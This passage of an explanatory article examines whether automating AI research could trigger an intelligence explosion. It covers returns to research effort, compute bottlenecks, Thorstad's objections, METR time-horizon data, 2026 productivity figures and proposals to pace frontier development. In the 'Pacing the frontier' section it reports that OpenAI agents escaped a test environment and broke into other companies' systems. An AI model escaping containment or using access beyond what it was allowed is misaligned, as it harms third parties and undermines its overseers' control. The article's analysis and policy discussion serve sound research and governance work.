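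No real program can become infinitely efficient, so *r* would have to fall before the nine months ended. If *r* were 0.8, efficiency would still grow about 120-fold in the first year and another eightfold in the second. A process that eventually slows could therefore still be very disruptive, especially since it would start with AI already able to do the work of the best researchers.

### Estimates of *r*

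People have done nearly all AI research so far, but the same relation between research and efficiency should hold for them. If both have grown at steady rates, *r* is simply one growth rate divided by the other. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study in which the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so *r* was about 4. They collected most of their other estimates from Epoch AI:

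| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They gave the most weight to image recognition. They then raised the figure to a best guess of 1 to 4, because it left out improvements made after a model's main training and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, each of which might double *r*. Finally, they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not. These adjustments are as large as the estimate itself and come from judgement, so we can't tell from the data alone whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1.

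Newer estimates point towards an explosion but aren't conclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate from the average of the central values that progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation.

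They also list reasons to distrust the figures. The studies measure how efficiently researchers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run the model. The studies also measure research effort crudely, by counting people who have published papers. And economists have tested equations like these only on growth rates far lower than those an intelligence explosion would involve.

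### Whether experiments need more computing power

The model above assumes that research needs only researchers. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a better algorithm doesn't produce chips. If every new idea needs a large test, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

How serious this is depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company will use about σ% more computing per researcher. Suppose labour and computing are equally important and a company multiplies its labour by 100 without buying any chips. If σ is 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour would take it past double.

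Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could measure how far the companies substituted computing for labor. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion if *r* is high enough. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically the same as zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

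The data can't show which version is right. There are 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on computing for research as on computing for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error of the same size every year wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over time, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

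Eth and Davidson answer the objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu respond in their second version that better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so an experiment that used less computing power than before would no longer be at the frontier. The main disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. Sometimes they can, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

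In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated the computing power it took to develop each of 36 innovations used to train two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed on eight advanced chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. But among the innovations that needed substantial resources, the computing power required had doubled every year.

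Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, but the expensive ones may matter most. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind almost all language models, brings large gains in large models but fairly small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, some apparent software progress came from having more hardware, and would slow once the hardware stopped growing.

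Training time is a separate obstacle, since a large training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, they could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computation. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. These methods would let progress keep accelerating, though an initial three-month run would delay it.

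### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024. His target was the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human intelligence. He argued that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom had not provided it. He also gave four reasons to doubt it:

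- Good ideas become harder to find.
- Progress in any complicated process tends to be held back by its slowest part.
- Computers face physical limits, such as energy and the size of atoms.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady, linear improvement in what computers can do, for example in chess.

For the first, Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But *r* already takes this into account. Davidson estimates that *r* is about 7 for computer hardware, because chips improved far more than the research effort grew, although he thinks this estimate may be somewhat too high. Ideas can come faster even as they become much harder to find, provided that each one adds enough to the workforce.

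Grace's advice about scales partly answers the last point. We can learn little about a feedback loop from a chess rating that rises in a straight line, because the loop depends on how much research an improved AI can do. If doubling an AI's efficiency doubles the number of AIs doing research, it doesn't matter that each gains only a few points on some test.

The objections about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. The kind of explosion Thorstad discusses has to continue through many doublings, and any one obstacle could end it. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero, but they argue that the limit is probably far away, because humans are the first species clever enough to do science and are unlikely to be near the maximum. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly *r* would fall. If *r* started at 1.2 and fell by 0.02 with each doubling, it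 would reach 1 after ten doublings, when software would be about a thousand times more efficient. Progress would then start to slow. Thorstad could fairly say that no singularity had occurred, although the world would have had only a few months to adjust to a very large change.

### What AI contributes to AI research now

Thorstad and the people he criticised had no AI systems that did research to observe. Some direct evidence has appeared since 2025, much of it from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months at first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a range of four to seven months for recent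 models, while Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. If the faster trend continued, by the middle of 2028 AI would complete tasks that take a person several months.

A 50% success rate is low for real work. A project of five such tasks in a row would succeed only 3% of the time if nobody corrected the failures. METR's tasks also have clear measures of success, which research often lacks. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

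The companies report rapid change in their own work. According to the same paper, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues add that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model did better than the company's human researchers 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

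None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, the researcher can work only about 1.7 times as fast. More lines of code may also mean longer programs rather than better ones.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and let them use AI on only some of them. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how useful they are now, but it is a good reason for caution about people's own estimates. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs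 at about four times.

### The models of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether gains of this size are enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
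2. Efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so *r* is about 1, and each further doubling of efficiency needs a doubling of research effort.
3. The extra 4.5 points must therefore at least double the research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI probably added little to researchers' productivity. Even if the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff is accurate, productivity rose by only about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

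This average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the rate would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. But the staff probably overestimated the gain, and a gain on engineering tasks raises total research effort by less, because research also uses computing power. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, one of the most important inputs to the calculation.

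Tadepalli objected to a different assumption of the standard model, that all research effort is one quantity. This would mean that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world, which he found implausible. He therefore separated progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

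An intelligence explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. Using Tadepalli's value for how well one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half of the tasks could multiply research effort by at most about six, even with unlimited computing power, while AI that can do 90% could multiply it by more than 300. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

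Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must be more than 1. Tadepalli estimated capability growth from METR's time horizons and took efficiency growth from earlier studies:

| Kind of progress | Central estimate of return | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model would. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

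The 49% is best read as a result about labour alone, because Tadepalli counts the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. If Whitfill and Wu's second result is right, there could be no explosion even in many of the simulations where both returns are above 1.

### Pacing the frontier

By the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies were treating the feedback loop as a practical problem. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training as a result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

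A week after the disclosure, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

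In the letter, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask for an immediate slowdown. They say it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race with much the same problem in 2013. OpenAI supported the letter as a company, in a statement that thezvi also reprints.

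Some politicians wanted the companies to act sooner. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety asked that the leading developers themselves coordinate to slow frontier AI development.

The same month, Chan and colleagues proposed more specific measures. They suggested that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI. These are largely the figures that Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues lacked. Chan and colleagues said governments could also place auditors inside the companies, develop ways to pause particular research workloads, and limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. They wanted governments to have these powers before an explosion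 began, because it could be over before a legislature finished debating it. They also warned that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, a 90-day wait delays about two-thirds of a doubling. If it doubled every week, the same wait would delay nearly thirteen doublings. The rule would therefore slow progress most in the case that worries its supporters, which is also when a company would have the most to gain by breaking it.
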